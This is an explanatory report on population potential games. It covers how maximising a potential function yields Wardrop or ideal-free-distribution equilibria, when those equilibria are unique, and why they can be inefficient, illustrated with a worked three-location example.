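# Population potential games: finding equilibria by maximising a potential function, and when the equilibrium distribution of agents is unique

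## Agents, locations and prices: the model and its equilibrium

A population game models a very large number of small decision-makers who each pick one option from a short list, where the value of an option depends on how many others pick it. The standard example is commuters choosing a route to work. Game theorists call some of these games potential games, because a single function of everyone's choices, the potential function, captures the incentives of all the decision-makers. Maximising that function gives a stable outcome. The idea of a stable outcome is older than the name "potential game", and traffic engineers, economists and ecologists each have their own word for it.

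### The model

The decision-makers, called agents, form a continuum with a fixed total mass M that can be divided in any proportion. Each agent is too small to move any price alone. Every agent chooses one location, which can be a place, a road, a market or anything else an agent can use. A distribution, or population state, is the list x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) of the masses at the locations. The masses are non-negative and add up to M.

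Agents may be of different types, where a type is a group of agents with the same values and the same permitted choices. The load of a location is the total mass of agents there, summed over all types. A single type is enough for now, and the load of location i is then xᵢ.

Each location has a value vᵢ to the agents and a price function pᵢ, which gives the cost an agent pays there as a function of the load. The payoff is the value minus the price:

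Fᵢ(x) = vᵢ − pᵢ(xᵢ)

The price need not be money; for drivers, it is delay. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, describes commuters who travel between two towns over a network of road links, where the delay on a path is the sum of the delays on its links. Two paths that share a bridge therefore share part of their price, which the formula above leaves out. Delay on a link typically changes little until the link becomes congested, and then it rises quickly. For firms choosing a district, the price is rent plus the business lost to nearby rivals. *Most likely retail agglomeration patterns* (2020) treats retailers who choose among zones in this way, as a continuum of identical agents.

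For foraging animals, the price is the food that others eat first. Cantrell, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution*, give a common formula, r(1 − m/K), for how well an animal does in a patch where its own kind has density m. Here r is the growth rate in an empty patch and K is the density the patch can sustain. The formula equals r − (r/K)m, a value r minus a price (r/K)m that rises linearly with density.

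The basic model also allows prices to fall as the load grows. Sandholm's example is the choice between technological standards, where each new user makes a standard more useful to the rest. *A unified theory of emergent equilibrium phenomena in active and passive matter* (2022), which applies Sandholm's framework to physics, sets out what the model requires. There must be many agents, each with little effect on the others, and a finite number of types. Agents must care only about how many agents make each choice, not about who makes it. Payoffs must be continuous, so that a tiny shift in the distribution never causes a jump in anyone's payoff.

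### Equilibrium

A distribution is an equilibrium when every location in use gives its users the highest payoff open to them. In symbols, x is an equilibrium if

xᵢ > 0 implies Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every location j.

In equilibrium, each occupied location must give agents at least as high a payoff as any other location. All occupied locations therefore have the same payoff level, which no empty location exceeds.

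Ecologists know this as the ideal free distribution, after work by Fretwell and Lucas. Animals that move freely end up equally well off in all occupied habitats and would do no better in an empty one. If the animals at each site share its food equally, the numbers of animals at two sites should be in the same ratio as the food supplies. Experimenters fed fish and ducks at two sites and found roughly that ratio, though Collins (2002) points out that in most of these experiments fewer animals used the better sites than predicted.

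The traffic version comes from the planner's problem of forecasting the effect of a new road. Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), objected to the usual method, in which the forecaster assumed a speed for the road and then sent every vehicle along the quickest route. Speed depends on traffic, so rerouting the vehicles changes the speeds used to choose their routes. Wardrop took a given flow of vehicles with several routes between one origin and one destination, and proposed two alternative rules for how the flow would divide. Under the equal-times rule, all routes in use take equally long, and a vehicle on any unused route would take longer. Under the least-average rule, the average journey time is as short as possible. He thought the equal-times rule quite likely in practice, since traffic should settle into a state where "no driver can reduce his journey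 time by choosing a new route".

If every route has the same value and its price is the journey time, the equilibrium condition is the equal-times rule, except that Wardrop required unused routes to be strictly slower. The modern form, which Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) state for whole networks in *Wardrop Equilibria*, allows ties. A route in use must have the lowest cost among the routes for that trip, but an unused route may have the same cost.

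The two rules can lead to very different outcomes. Correa and Stier-Moses imagine two roads, one of which always takes one unit of time (say an hour), while the other takes fⁿ hours when a share f of the drivers use it. The second road never takes longer than the first, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and spends an hour. If n is 100 and 5 per cent of the drivers take the fixed road instead, the rest travel in about 21 seconds, and the average falls to a little over three minutes. Nobody is worse off than in equilibrium, but this arrangement cannot last if drivers choose for themselves, because those on the fixed road would rather switch.

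The condition is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own choice, and Sandholm calls it that. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten recast the equal-times rule as an optimisation problem in 1956, and Charnes and Cooper noted the relation to Nash equilibrium soon after, as Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) recount in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*. In a game with a finite number of players, though, a driver considering a new route has to count the extra delay that their own car would cause there, whereas Wardrop's drivers compare the current travel times.

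### Why one agent does not count

Suppose the delay on a road grows by one minute for every thousand cars. One more car then adds 0.06 seconds, too little for a sensible driver to take into account. But with finitely many cars the effect is never exactly zero, so an exact theory has to include it in every formula.

Aumann (1964) argued in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that economists had been using the wrong mathematics for perfect competition. They assumed that no trader could influence prices, but their models had a finite number of traders, each with some influence. He proposed a continuum of traders instead, like the points on a line. Totals then become integrals, which don't change when the integrand changes at a single point, so one trader has no effect on them.

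With a continuum of agents, each one can take prices as given, so we can check for an equilibrium by comparing payoffs at one distribution, without recomputing them for each possible move. Masses can also take fractional values, so we can use calculus. Aumann compared this approach to fluid mechanics, which does not track each molecule. He also showed that the idealisation can change the results. In his market, the outcomes that no group of traders can improve on by trading among themselves are exactly the competitive ones for a continuum of traders, but not for any finite number.

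The continuum idealisation fails when an agent is large. Aumann's example was General Motors. Another would be a supermarket chain choosing a district, since its arrival changes the rents and competition that influenced its choice. When every agent is small but not infinitesimal, the error is limited. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when prices rise steadily, the loads in a finite game differ from the continuum loads by at most a constant times the square root of the largest player's weight.

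### Slopes and concave functions

The rest of this report uses slopes and gradients. The slope of a function is the rate at which it rises as its input grows. The price function 0.3a, where a is the load, has slope 0.3 because each extra unit of load adds 0.3 to the price. A function of several inputs has one slope for each input, and the list of these slopes is its gradient. For example, the height of a hillside depends on position, and its gradient at any point consists of the slope going east and the slope going north.

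A function is concave if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never dips below the straight line joining them. A concave function can reach its maximum at many points, as does the outline of a roof with sloping sides and a flat top.

A strictly concave function lies above every chord except at the chord's two ends. For example, f(x) = 6x − x² equals 5 at both x = 1 and x = 5, so the chord between those points is level at height 5, while the function reaches 9 at x = 3. A strictly concave function can't have two highest points, because if two points tied, the function would be higher between them.

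That argument requires the points between any two distributions to be distributions too. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of all distributions is convex because a weighted average of two distributions also has non-negative masses that add up to M. With three locations, the set is a triangle whose corners are the distributions that put everyone in one location.

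### Three locations

The example used from here on has 100 units of agents, all of one type, and three locations, A, B and C, with loads a, b and c.

| Location | Value | Price | Payoff | Payoff at (50, 50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.3a | 20 − 0.3a | 5 |
| B | 14 | 0.1b | 14 − 0.1b | 9 |
| C | 4 | 0.1c | 4 − 0.1c | 4 |

Location A is the most attractive when empty, but its price rises three times as fast as the others' prices. Location C is unattractive even when empty.

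An even split between A and B, written (50, 50, 0), is not an equilibrium. In the last column of the table, agents at A receive 5 but could receive 9 at B, so they would move there. Agents at B already have the highest payoff and would stay. Nobody would move to C, where an arriving agent would receive 4. Only the differences between payoffs matter, so adding 100 to all three would not change any agent's choice.

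Sandholm gives an equivalent test that examines the whole population in one step. Freeze the payoffs at their current levels and ask whether any other distribution y would collect a larger total. A distribution x is an equilibrium exactly when

y₁F₁(x) + … + yₙFₙ(x) ≤ x₁F₁(x) + … + xₙFₙ(x) for every distribution y.

At (50, 50, 0) the population's total payoff is 50 × 5 + 50 × 9 = 700. If those payoffs stayed fixed and all 100 units were at B, the total would be 900, so (50, 50, 0) is not an equilibrium.

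Payoffs change as agents move. If one unit moves from A to B, the payoff becomes 5.3 at A and 8.9 at B, so the agents still at A also want to move. If all fifty move at once, the distribution becomes (0, 100, 0). The payoff is then 4 at B and 20 at the empty A, so every agent would prefer to be at A.

### Why an equilibrium can be hard to find

Each agent's best choice depends on the distribution of agents, which their choices determine. In equilibrium, every agent's choice must be best given that distribution. One could look for an equilibrium by guessing which locations are in use, setting their payoffs equal, solving for the loads, and checking that no empty location offers a higher payoff. But there are seven possible guesses with three locations and more than a quadrillion with fifty.

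For parallel routes, Wardrop found the equilibrium by searching over one number, the journey time shared by all the routes in use. Given a guess at this time, a route that is slower even when empty gets no traffic, and every other route gets just enough to slow it to the guess. The guess is right when the flows add up to the total traffic. This method relies on every driver having the same routes to choose from, and on each route's time depending only on its own flow. For a network of roads, Wardrop could suggest only a general approach.

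Sandholm uses the Kakutani fixed-point theorem to prove that every population game has at least one equilibrium, but the theorem does not provide a method for finding one. Letting agents adjust until nobody wants to move may not work either. In a population version of rock-paper-scissors, agents switch to paper when most play rock, then to scissors when most play paper, and the population can cycle indefinitely. Sandholm adds that the assumption that people will play an equilibrium is least convincing when proving existence requires the full power of fixed-point theory.

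In games with finitely many players, computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when there are only two players, as *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) recounts. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient way of finding one is known. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

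Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, shows that equilibria can still be hard to compute when only the number of players choosing each option matters, as on a road. With n players, a fixed number of options and payoffs between 0 and 1, known algorithms find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time (a fixed power of the input's length) if each player may still be able to gain somewhat more than 1/n by switching options. If the allowed gain is only 1/n, the running time must grow faster than any fixed power of n, even with three options, provided that the standard problem behind PPAD takes exponential time, as many theorists suppose. The players in Liu's games can each have a different payoff table, and payoffs can jump when one more player chooses an option. In the three-location game, all agents face the same payoffs, and each price rises linearly with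 its own load.

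## What makes a game a potential game

The three-location game has a potential function. Its slope as the load at A grows is the payoff at A, its slope as the load at B grows is the payoff at B, and the same goes for C. In symbols, f is a potential function for the payoffs F₁, …, Fₙ if

∂f/∂xᵢ (x) = Fᵢ(x) for every location i and every distribution x,

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of f when the mass at location i grows and the other masses stay the same. In other words, the gradient of f is the list of payoffs. Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, gave this definition for a continuum of agents.

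The word "potential" comes from physics (Milchtaich, 2024, *Potential in Population Games*), where it means a quantity with a value at each point in space, whose slopes give the force at that point. In a game, the incentive to move corresponds to the force. If a few agents move from location j to location i, the potential f changes at the rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ, which equals each agent's gain from moving. Profitable moves therefore raise f, so nobody can gain by moving when f is at its maximum.

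Having a potential is a strong requirement because the n payoff functions must all be partial derivatives of a single function, and most lists of n functions are not.

### The potential for location choice

When the payoff at location i is vᵢ − pᵢ(xᵢ), the potential is easy to build one location at a time. The term vᵢxᵢ has slope vᵢ. A function with slope pᵢ(xᵢ) is the area under the price curve between zero and the load, which is an integral. Subtracting the area from the value term and adding up over the locations gives

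f(x) = Σᵢ [ vᵢxᵢ − ∫₀^xᵢ pᵢ(z) dz ].

At location A the price is 0.3a, so the area under the price curve is a triangle with base a and height 0.3a, or 0.15a². The whole potential is

f(a, b, c) = 20a − 0.15a² + 14b − 0.05b² + 4c − 0.05c².

The slope of the potential in a is 20 − 0.3a, which is the payoff at A, and the other two slopes match their payoffs in the same way. At the even split (50, 50, 0), the potential is 1,200. Moving one unit of agents from A to B raises it to 1,203.8. The first agents to move gain 4 and the last gain 3.6, so the potential rises by the average gain, 3.8.

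The integral can be read as a billing scheme in which agents arrive at A one after another and each pays only the price at the moment of arrival. The first would pay almost nothing and the fiftieth would pay 15. The potential is the total that all agents would keep under this scheme. In the actual game, all fifty agents at A pay 15, so the total payoff at (50, 50, 0) is only 700.

The potential therefore doesn't measure how well off the population is. When that one unit moves from A to B, the total payoff rises by 13.6, far more than 3.8. The movers end up 3.9 better off, the 49 units still at A gain 0.3 each, and the 50 units already at B lose 0.1 each. The potential leaves out the effects on people who don't move, just as the movers ignore them. Sandholm identifies a class of games where the potential and the total payoff agree up to a constant factor. For instance, if all values are zero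 and every price is proportional to its load, the potential is exactly half the total payoff.

The formula also works when prices fall as the load grows, as with technological standards, because the area under the price curve still grows with the load at a rate equal to the price.

### Several types

Agents of different types can attach different values to the same location while facing the same price there. Write vᵢᵗ for the value of location i to type t, xᵢᵗ for the mass of type t at i, and Lᵢ for the load of location i. The potential is

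f(x) = Σₜ Σᵢ vᵢᵗxᵢᵗ − Σᵢ ∫₀^Lᵢ pᵢ(z) dz.

The potential multiplies each type's values by that type's own masses, but it integrates each location's price up to the total load there. Suppose 40 of the 100 agents in the example value A at 16 instead of 20. If a₁ is the mass of the other agents at A and a₂ is the mass of these agents there, the first part of the potential becomes 20a₁ + 16a₂ − 0.15(a₁ + a₂)². Its slope in a₂ is 16 − 0.3(a₁ + a₂), which is the payoff at A for an agent who values it at 16. If a type is not allowed to use a location, its mass there doesn't appear in the formula.

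The number of types can be infinite. Milchtaich gives the same formula for a population in which every agent has different values, with an integral over agents in place of the sum over types.

### Externality symmetry

For general payoffs, where a price may depend on several loads at once, it is not obvious whether a potential exists, but this can be tested without finding one.

Suppose f is a potential. Add a small mass δ at location i, and then a small mass ε at location j. The first step raises f by about δFᵢ. The second raises it by about ε(Fⱼ + δ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ), because the newcomers at i have already changed the payoff at j. In the opposite order, the two steps add εFⱼ and then δ(Fᵢ + ε ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ). Both orders end at the same distribution, so f must rise by the same total amount. Cancelling the common terms leaves

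∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ = ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ for every pair of locations i and j.

Sandholm calls this condition externality symmetry, where an externality is an effect of one person's choice on other people. It requires that one more agent at i change the payoff at j exactly as one more agent at j changes the payoff at i. For smooth payoffs, the condition is also sufficient for a potential function to exist. If it holds everywhere, the total payoff collected as agents are added doesn't depend on the order in which they are added, so one can define f(x) as the total along any path from empty locations to x.

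Games in which the price at each location depends only on how many agents are there always satisfy the symmetry condition. One more agent at A lowers the payoff at A by 0.3 but does not change the payoffs at B or C, and one more agent at B or C does not change the payoff at A, so the cross-effects between locations are all zero. With several types there are also cross-effects within a location, but these are equal too, because an extra agent of either type at A lowers the other type's payoff there by 0.3.

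Drivers on overlapping routes delay one another, but the game is still a potential game because these effects are symmetric. Suppose two routes to work share only a bridge, where each extra car adds 0.02 seconds to the crossing. One more driver on either route then delays each driver on the other by 0.02 seconds. Sandholm shows that for any two routes, both effects equal the sum of the delay slopes over the streets they share. The potential is minus the sum, over streets, of the area under each street's delay curve up to its total traffic. The same argument works whenever each option is a bundle of shared facilities and the bundle's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from its parts.

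For example, *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding* (Fujishima and Matsumoto, 2026) studies the Seibu Shinjuku Line, which carries commuters from 27 stations into central Tokyo. Commuters choose among trains that differ in arrival time, speed and crowding. If one passenger boards far from the centre and another boards the same train closer in, they share only the last part of the journey and add to each other's discomfort only there. Passengers on different trains do not crowd each other.

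The commuting study also uses the potential to describe long-run behaviour. If commuters revise their choices now and then, with some randomness, the potential gives an explicit formula for how often each pattern of train use occurs in the long run. Fitting that formula to a 2015 survey gives estimates that arriving a minute early is as bad for a commuter as 0.39 minutes of extra travel, and arriving a minute late as bad as 0.49. A crowding rate of 100 per cent adds the equivalent of only 0.04 minutes of travel to each minute's ride. The crowding estimate is shaky, since it drops to zero under some assumptions about when people want to arrive.

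### Only payoff differences matter

Externality symmetry concerns the effect of adding one agent at i. If the total mass is fixed, an agent can be added at i only by removing one from elsewhere. Computing the effect therefore requires payoffs for a larger population, and the game does not specify those payoffs.

Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, showed that this problem makes the test unreliable. One of his examples has a population of mass 1 and two options with payoffs

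F₁ = 4x₁ and F₂ = 3x₁ + 2x₂.

A game that fails the symmetry test under one extension of its payoffs may still be a potential game, because another extension might pass. Suppose F₁ = 4x₁, while F₂ rises by 3 per unit of x₁. The cross-effects are then 0 and 3, so this version fails. But x₁ + x₂ always equals 1, so adding 3(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to F₁ doesn't change the payoffs agents face. It gives F₁ = 7x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, which makes both cross-effects 3, and the game passes.

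Since agents only compare payoffs, his repair asks a potential function to reproduce the differences between payoffs, not their levels:

∂f/∂xⱼ − ∂f/∂xᵢ = Fⱼ − Fᵢ for every i and j.

In the example, f = ½x₁² + x₂² works because its slopes, x₁ and 2x₂, differ by x₁ − 2x₂, as the payoffs do. The corresponding test uses only shifts of agents that keep the total fixed. For any two such shifts, one from i to j and one from k to l, the change in Fⱼ − Fᵢ when a little mass moves from k to l must equal the change in Fₗ − Fₖ when the same mass moves from i to j.

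When the total mass is fixed, the old and new definitions cover the same games. Sandholm proves that if a game has a potential in the new sense, its payoffs can always be extended to satisfy the old definition. The new test just makes it unnecessary to find that extension.

The shift test also shows that every game with one type and two locations has a potential. Agents can only move between the two locations, so the test compares a shift with itself. For any continuous payoffs, the potential is the integral of F₁ − F₂ from zero to x₁.

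The old definition still applies when agents can stay out. Suppose the payoff at each location depends on its own load and on the total number of people who go out, because total traffic in town makes some places harder to reach than others. If everybody must go out, the total is constant, its effect on each location's value is fixed, and the game has a potential. If agents may stay at home for a payoff of zero, the level of each payoff matters because agents compare it with zero. One more agent at any location also affects every location through the total, so externality symmetry holds only if the total affects all locations equally.

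### Potential along straight lines

Sandholm's definitions rely on a finite list of locations. Milchtaich gives a broader definition that needs only a convex set of possible population states. Let g(x, z) be what agents would collect if they spread themselves out according to x while the payoffs stayed as they are at z. In the location game this is x₁F₁(z) + … + xₙFₙ(z), the frozen-payoff total in Sandholm's equilibrium test. Now move the population in a straight line from a distribution y to a distribution x, so that after a fraction p of the way it is at z = px + (1 − p)y. A function f is a potential if, for every x and y and at every point on the way,

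df/dp = g(x, z) − g(y, z).

The potential must rise at a rate equal to the advantage of choosing according to x rather than y, given the population's current distribution.

In the three-location game, let the fifty units at A move steadily to B as p goes from 0 to 1, so that (50, 50, 0) becomes (0, 100, 0). The right-hand side is 50 times the payoff at B minus the payoff at A, or 200 − 1,000p. It starts positive and soon turns negative as B fills up and A empties. Integrating it from p = 0 to p = 1 gives −300, which matches the fall in the potential from 1,200 to 900. The definition can also be used to compute the potential everywhere, by choosing any starting distribution and integrating along straight lines from it.

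For a finite list of locations with continuous payoffs, this definition covers the same games as Sandholm's repaired one. It helps in other cases, such as when every agent is a different type or the choices form a continuum. It also covers many games with a finite number of players, where it gives the same potential as the usual definition. *Economic Theory* published the paper, *Potential in population games*, in August 2026.

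### A game with no potential

One-way spillovers can rule out a potential. Consider three locations and a population of mass 1, with payoffs

F₁ = −(x₁ + x₂), F₂ = −(x₂ + x₃), F₃ = −(x₃ + x₁).

Agents at each location are worse off when there are more agents there or at the next location round the circle, but the number at the previous location doesn't affect them. This can happen on a roundabout if the queue for each exit backs up past the exit before it.

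One more agent at location 2 lowers F₁ by 1, while one more agent at location 1 does not change F₂. The example with payoffs 4x₁ and 3x₁ + 2x₂ showed that unequal effects like these do not rule out a potential function, so we have to compare two shifts of agents between locations.

Moving a small mass m from location 1 to location 3 lowers F₂ by m, because x₃ grows, and raises F₁ by m, because x₁ shrinks. The advantage of location 2 over location 1 therefore falls by 2m. Moving m from location 1 to location 2 instead, starting from the same distribution, raises F₃ by m, because x₁ shrinks, and leaves F₁ the same, because x₁ + x₂ does not change. The advantage of location 3 over location 1 therefore rises by m. If the game had a potential, these two changes in advantage would be equal, so it has none.

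Moving everyone round the circle also shows that the game has no potential. Suppose everyone starts at location 1, where the payoff is −1. The payoff at location 2 is 0, so agents gain by moving there, and this remains true until the last one has arrived. The payoff at location 2 is then −1 and the payoff at location 3 is 0, so everyone gains by moving to 3, and then back to 1 in the same way. A potential would have to rise on each of the three moves and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible. Agents need not go round for ever, however, and the game has exactly one equilibrium, the even split.

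Real traffic has one-way effects of this kind. Where a side road gives way to a main road, an extra car on the main road delays the cars waiting to join it, but an extra waiting car hardly affects traffic on the main road. Beckmann's potential for road traffic assumed that the travel time on each road depends only on the flow on that road, which rules out such effects.

Symmetry can also fail when agents take up different amounts of room. Suppose cars and lorries choose between two roads, a lorry counts as three cars, and each car's worth of traffic on a road costs every user there 0.1. If one lorry changes roads, the price gap between the roads shifts by 0.6 for car drivers, but if one car changes roads, it shifts by only 0.2 for lorry drivers. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) shows that a potential generally does not exist when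 agents contribute unequally to congestion. The paper applies its model to electric cars choosing charging stations, where some drivers need much more energy than others.

The lorry example can be fixed, though, by multiplying all the lorry drivers' payoffs by three. Their ranking of the two roads stays the same, so the equilibria do too, and both shifts now change the gap by 0.6. This works because the price for everyone on a road depends on a single number, the weighted traffic there. Dupont and colleagues allow prices that depend on several features of the users at once. Two agents' relative contributions to the price can then vary with the mix of users, in which case no fixed multiplier will balance them.

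Sandholm's frozen-payoff inequality does not use f, so it remains a valid equilibrium condition when a game has no potential. It is a variational inequality, and Boyce and colleagues recount how Smith in 1979 and Dafermos in 1980 used this form to handle road networks without symmetry. Solving a variational inequality usually means solving a series of optimisation problems instead of one. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) introduces a measure of how close a game is to having a potential, and applies it to auctions and contests, among other games.

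### Where the idea came from

The first potential for a population of this kind came from the study of road traffic, and its inventors did not think of it as game theory. Martin Beckmann, an economist at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, began the work with two colleagues in 1951. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) published the result as a RAND report, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, which became a book in 1956. When the number of trips is fixed, their optimisation version of the equal-times rule amounts to minimising the sum of the areas under the delay curves.

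Beckmann and his co-authors derived this result using the conditions for a constrained maximum that Kuhn and Tucker had just published, now known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, thinks this was the first time economists used those conditions to formulate a new problem. The book had eight favourable reviews, but Boyce and colleagues note that no reviewer saw how important the network result was. Beckmann and his co-authors offered no method for computing a solution because computers were too primitive. In 1971 and 1972 Dafermos extended the result to roads that affect one another and to several classes of driver, provided the effects were symmetric.

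Game theorists developed the idea separately. Rosenthal (1973) used a potential, with a sum instead of the integral, to prove that congestion games with finitely many players have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Monderer and Shapley (1996) introduced the term "potential game". In their definition, whenever one player changes strategy, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in the potential. They also showed that the finite games with this property are essentially Rosenthal's congestion games, though Sandholm notes that this equivalence fails for a continuum of agents. In biology, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1988) built on older work in population genetics by Fisher and Kimura to show that natural selection can increase a potential.

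Sandholm's 2001 paper in the *Journal of Economic Theory* combined these lines of work. Its games are the limits of Monderer and Shapley's finite games with identical, anonymous players as the number of players grows.

In this work, each agent picks from a finite list. Cheung and Lahkar (2018), in *Nonatomic potential games*, extended the theory to agents who choose from a continuum. Their main example is Cournot competition, in which many small firms each choose how much to produce and the market price depends on total output. For games like this, where other agents' choices affect an agent's payoff only through a total, they replace the potential, a function of the whole distribution of choices, with a function of one variable that is enough to describe the equilibria.

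## Why maximising the potential gives an equilibrium

In a potential game, finding an equilibrium becomes a maximisation problem: choose the distribution x that makes f(x) as large as possible, subject to

x₁ + … + xₙ = M, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every location i.

The previous section showed that profitable moves raise f, so every maximiser of f is an equilibrium. The KKT conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained maximum, hold at every equilibrium and nowhere else.

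### The KKT conditions

The method attaches a number, the multiplier, to each constraint. Write μ for the multiplier of the total mass and λᵢ for the multiplier of the constraint xᵢ ≥ 0. A distribution x satisfies the KKT conditions if there are numbers μ and λ₁, …, λₙ such that, for every location i,

∂f/∂xᵢ (x) = μ − λᵢ,

λᵢxᵢ = 0,

λᵢ ≥ 0.

Sandholm proves that these are exactly the equilibrium conditions, and the proof takes only a few lines.

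Suppose that x is an equilibrium. Let μ be the highest payoff at x, and let λᵢ = μ − Fᵢ(x) be the shortfall at location i. The partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ is Fᵢ(x), which equals μ − λᵢ. No location has a payoff above μ, so λᵢ ≥ 0. If location i is in use, its payoff is μ by the equilibrium condition, so λᵢ = 0. If it is empty, xᵢ = 0. In both cases λᵢxᵢ = 0.

Suppose that x satisfies the KKT conditions. If location i is in use, then xᵢ > 0, so λᵢxᵢ = 0 implies λᵢ = 0 and therefore Fᵢ(x) = μ. The payoff at any other location j is Fⱼ(x) = μ − λⱼ, which is at most μ because λⱼ ≥ 0. So no agent can get a higher payoff by moving, and x is an equilibrium.

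The multiplier μ is thus the payoff that every agent receives in equilibrium, and λᵢ is the amount by which the payoff at an empty location i falls short of it. If f reproduces only the differences between payoffs, μ can differ from the common payoff, but each λᵢ still equals the shortfall. With several types, each type has its own total mass and therefore its own μ.

### Solving the three-location example

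Suppose first that all three locations are in use. Then every λᵢ is zero and

20 − 0.3a = 14 − 0.1b = 4 − 0.1c = μ.

Together with a + b + c = 100, this gives μ ≈ 6.3 and c ≈ −23, which is impossible because c cannot be negative. If only A and B are in use, 20 − 0.3a must equal 14 − 0.1b with a + b = 100. This gives a = 40 and b = 60, with a payoff of 8 at both locations. An agent moving to C, which is empty, would get 4. All the conditions hold with μ = 8 and a shortfall of 4 at C, so (40, 60, 0) is an equilibrium. Its potential is 800 − 240 + 840 − 180 = 1,220.

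To check that this is the maximum, rewrite the potential around the equilibrium. For any distribution of the 100 units,

f(a, b, c) = 1,220 − 4c − 0.15(a − 40)² − 0.05(b − 60)² − 0.05c².

Every term after 1,220 is zero or negative, so no distribution has a higher potential. The even split (50, 50, 0), for instance, has a potential of 1,220 − 15 − 5 = 1,200. The term −4c is the shortfall at C, so each unit of agents sent there lowers the potential by at least 4.

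The multipliers are also shadow prices, because they measure how the maximum potential responds to a small change in a constraint. With 101 units of agents instead of 100, the maximum would rise by 7.96, close to μ = 8. If a rule forced one unit of agents to use C, the maximum would fall by 4.09, close to the shortfall of 4. That shortfall is also the smallest subsidy to C that would make agents willing to move there.

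The same relation holds in road networks where many groups of drivers make different trips. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove that when the demand for a trip grows, the minimum of Beckmann's function, which is minus the highest potential, rises at a rate equal to the equilibrium travel cost of that trip. Their proof assumes only that delays are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. On Sioux Falls, a standard test network, their computed rates and travel costs agreed to within a billionth.

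### Existence

Any maximiser of the potential is an equilibrium, so an equilibrium exists if the potential has a maximiser. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set always reaches a maximum. The set of distributions is bounded because every load is between zero and M, and it is closed because it includes its edges, where some locations are empty. The potential is continuous, so it has a maximiser. Proving that a potential game has an equilibrium therefore doesn't require the Kakutani fixed-point theorem.

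Both parts of the argument are needed. Suppose a rule required some agents at every location but set no minimum number, so that the set of allowed distributions left out its edges. In the example, the potential would approach 1,220 as the number of agents at C approached zero, but no allowed distribution would reach it, and at every allowed distribution some agents would want to move.

Payoffs must be continuous too. Suppose 100 units of agents choose between a location that always pays 5 and a second that pays 10 when its load is at most 50 and 2 when its load is higher. Agents want to move to the second location when its load is at most 50 and to leave it when its load is higher, so no distribution is an equilibrium. The formula for the potential still has a maximum at a load of 50, but the function has a corner there, so its slope no longer gives the payoffs.

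### Equilibria that do not maximise the potential

Not every equilibrium is a maximiser. Sandholm's example is a population of mass 1 that chooses between two options with payoffs

F₁ = x₁ and F₂ = x₂.

Suppose each agent wants to do what most others do, as when people choose between two messaging systems, and the potential is f = ½(x₁² + x₂²). It reaches its maximum, ½, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where everyone makes the same choice. At (½, ½) both options have payoff ½, so nobody gains by switching, and the KKT conditions hold with μ = ½ and no shortfalls. But if a share ½ + d of the agents chooses the first option, the potential is ¼ + d², so the even split has the lowest potential of all distributions.

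The first-order conditions depend only on the slope of f, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. An even split is an equilibrium only because a single agent's switch does not change the shares. With N players, one who switched would raise the share of the new option to ½ + 1/N and so gain 1/N. Even with a continuum of agents, a small shift in either direction gives the more popular option the higher payoff, so a real population would probably not stay at the even split.

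Sandholm also describes a version with three options, which pay x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃. It has seven equilibria, one for each possible set of options in use. Four of them, such as (⅔, ⅓, 0), are not local maximisers of the potential. The other three put everyone on one option, and each has a higher potential than any distribution near it. A local maximiser can still be far from the best equilibrium. If everyone chooses the first option, each agent receives 1 and the potential is ½, whereas if everyone chooses the third, each receives 3 and the potential is 1½.

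These complications disappear if the potential is concave. Let y be an equilibrium and x any other distribution. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

f(x) ≤ f(y) + (x₁ − y₁)F₁(y) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)Fₙ(y).

The sum on the right is the change in total payoff if the population moved from y to x while payoffs stayed at their values at y. Since y is an equilibrium, that change is at most zero, so f(x) ≤ f(y). Every equilibrium is therefore a global maximiser. Milchtaich proves the same result for his broader definition of a potential, using the fact that if a concave function does not rise at the start of a straight line, it does not rise later along that line.

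In the location game, the potential f is concave if no price falls as its load grows, because the area under each price curve is then convex and subtracting it leaves a concave function. When f is concave, maximising it finds all the equilibria, and if f is strictly concave there is only one.

### The potential is not a measure of welfare

The equilibrium of the three-location example has the highest potential, but not the highest total payoff.

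| Distribution | Payoffs at A, B, C | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | 5, 9, 4 | 1,200 | 700 |
| (40, 60, 0) | 8, 8, 4 | 1,220 | 800 |
| (30, 60, 10) | 11, 8, 3 | 1,160 | 840 |

Moving ten units of agents from A to C raises the total payoff from 800 to 840. The 30 units that stay at A gain 3 each and nothing changes at B, but the ten that move lose 5 each, so no agent would choose to be among them.

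The equilibrium is inefficient because agents ignore that their arrival raises the price others pay. Drivers' own choices fail to minimise total travel time for the same reason, an explanation that Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, trace back to Dupuit in 1849, Pigou in 1920 and Knight in 1924.

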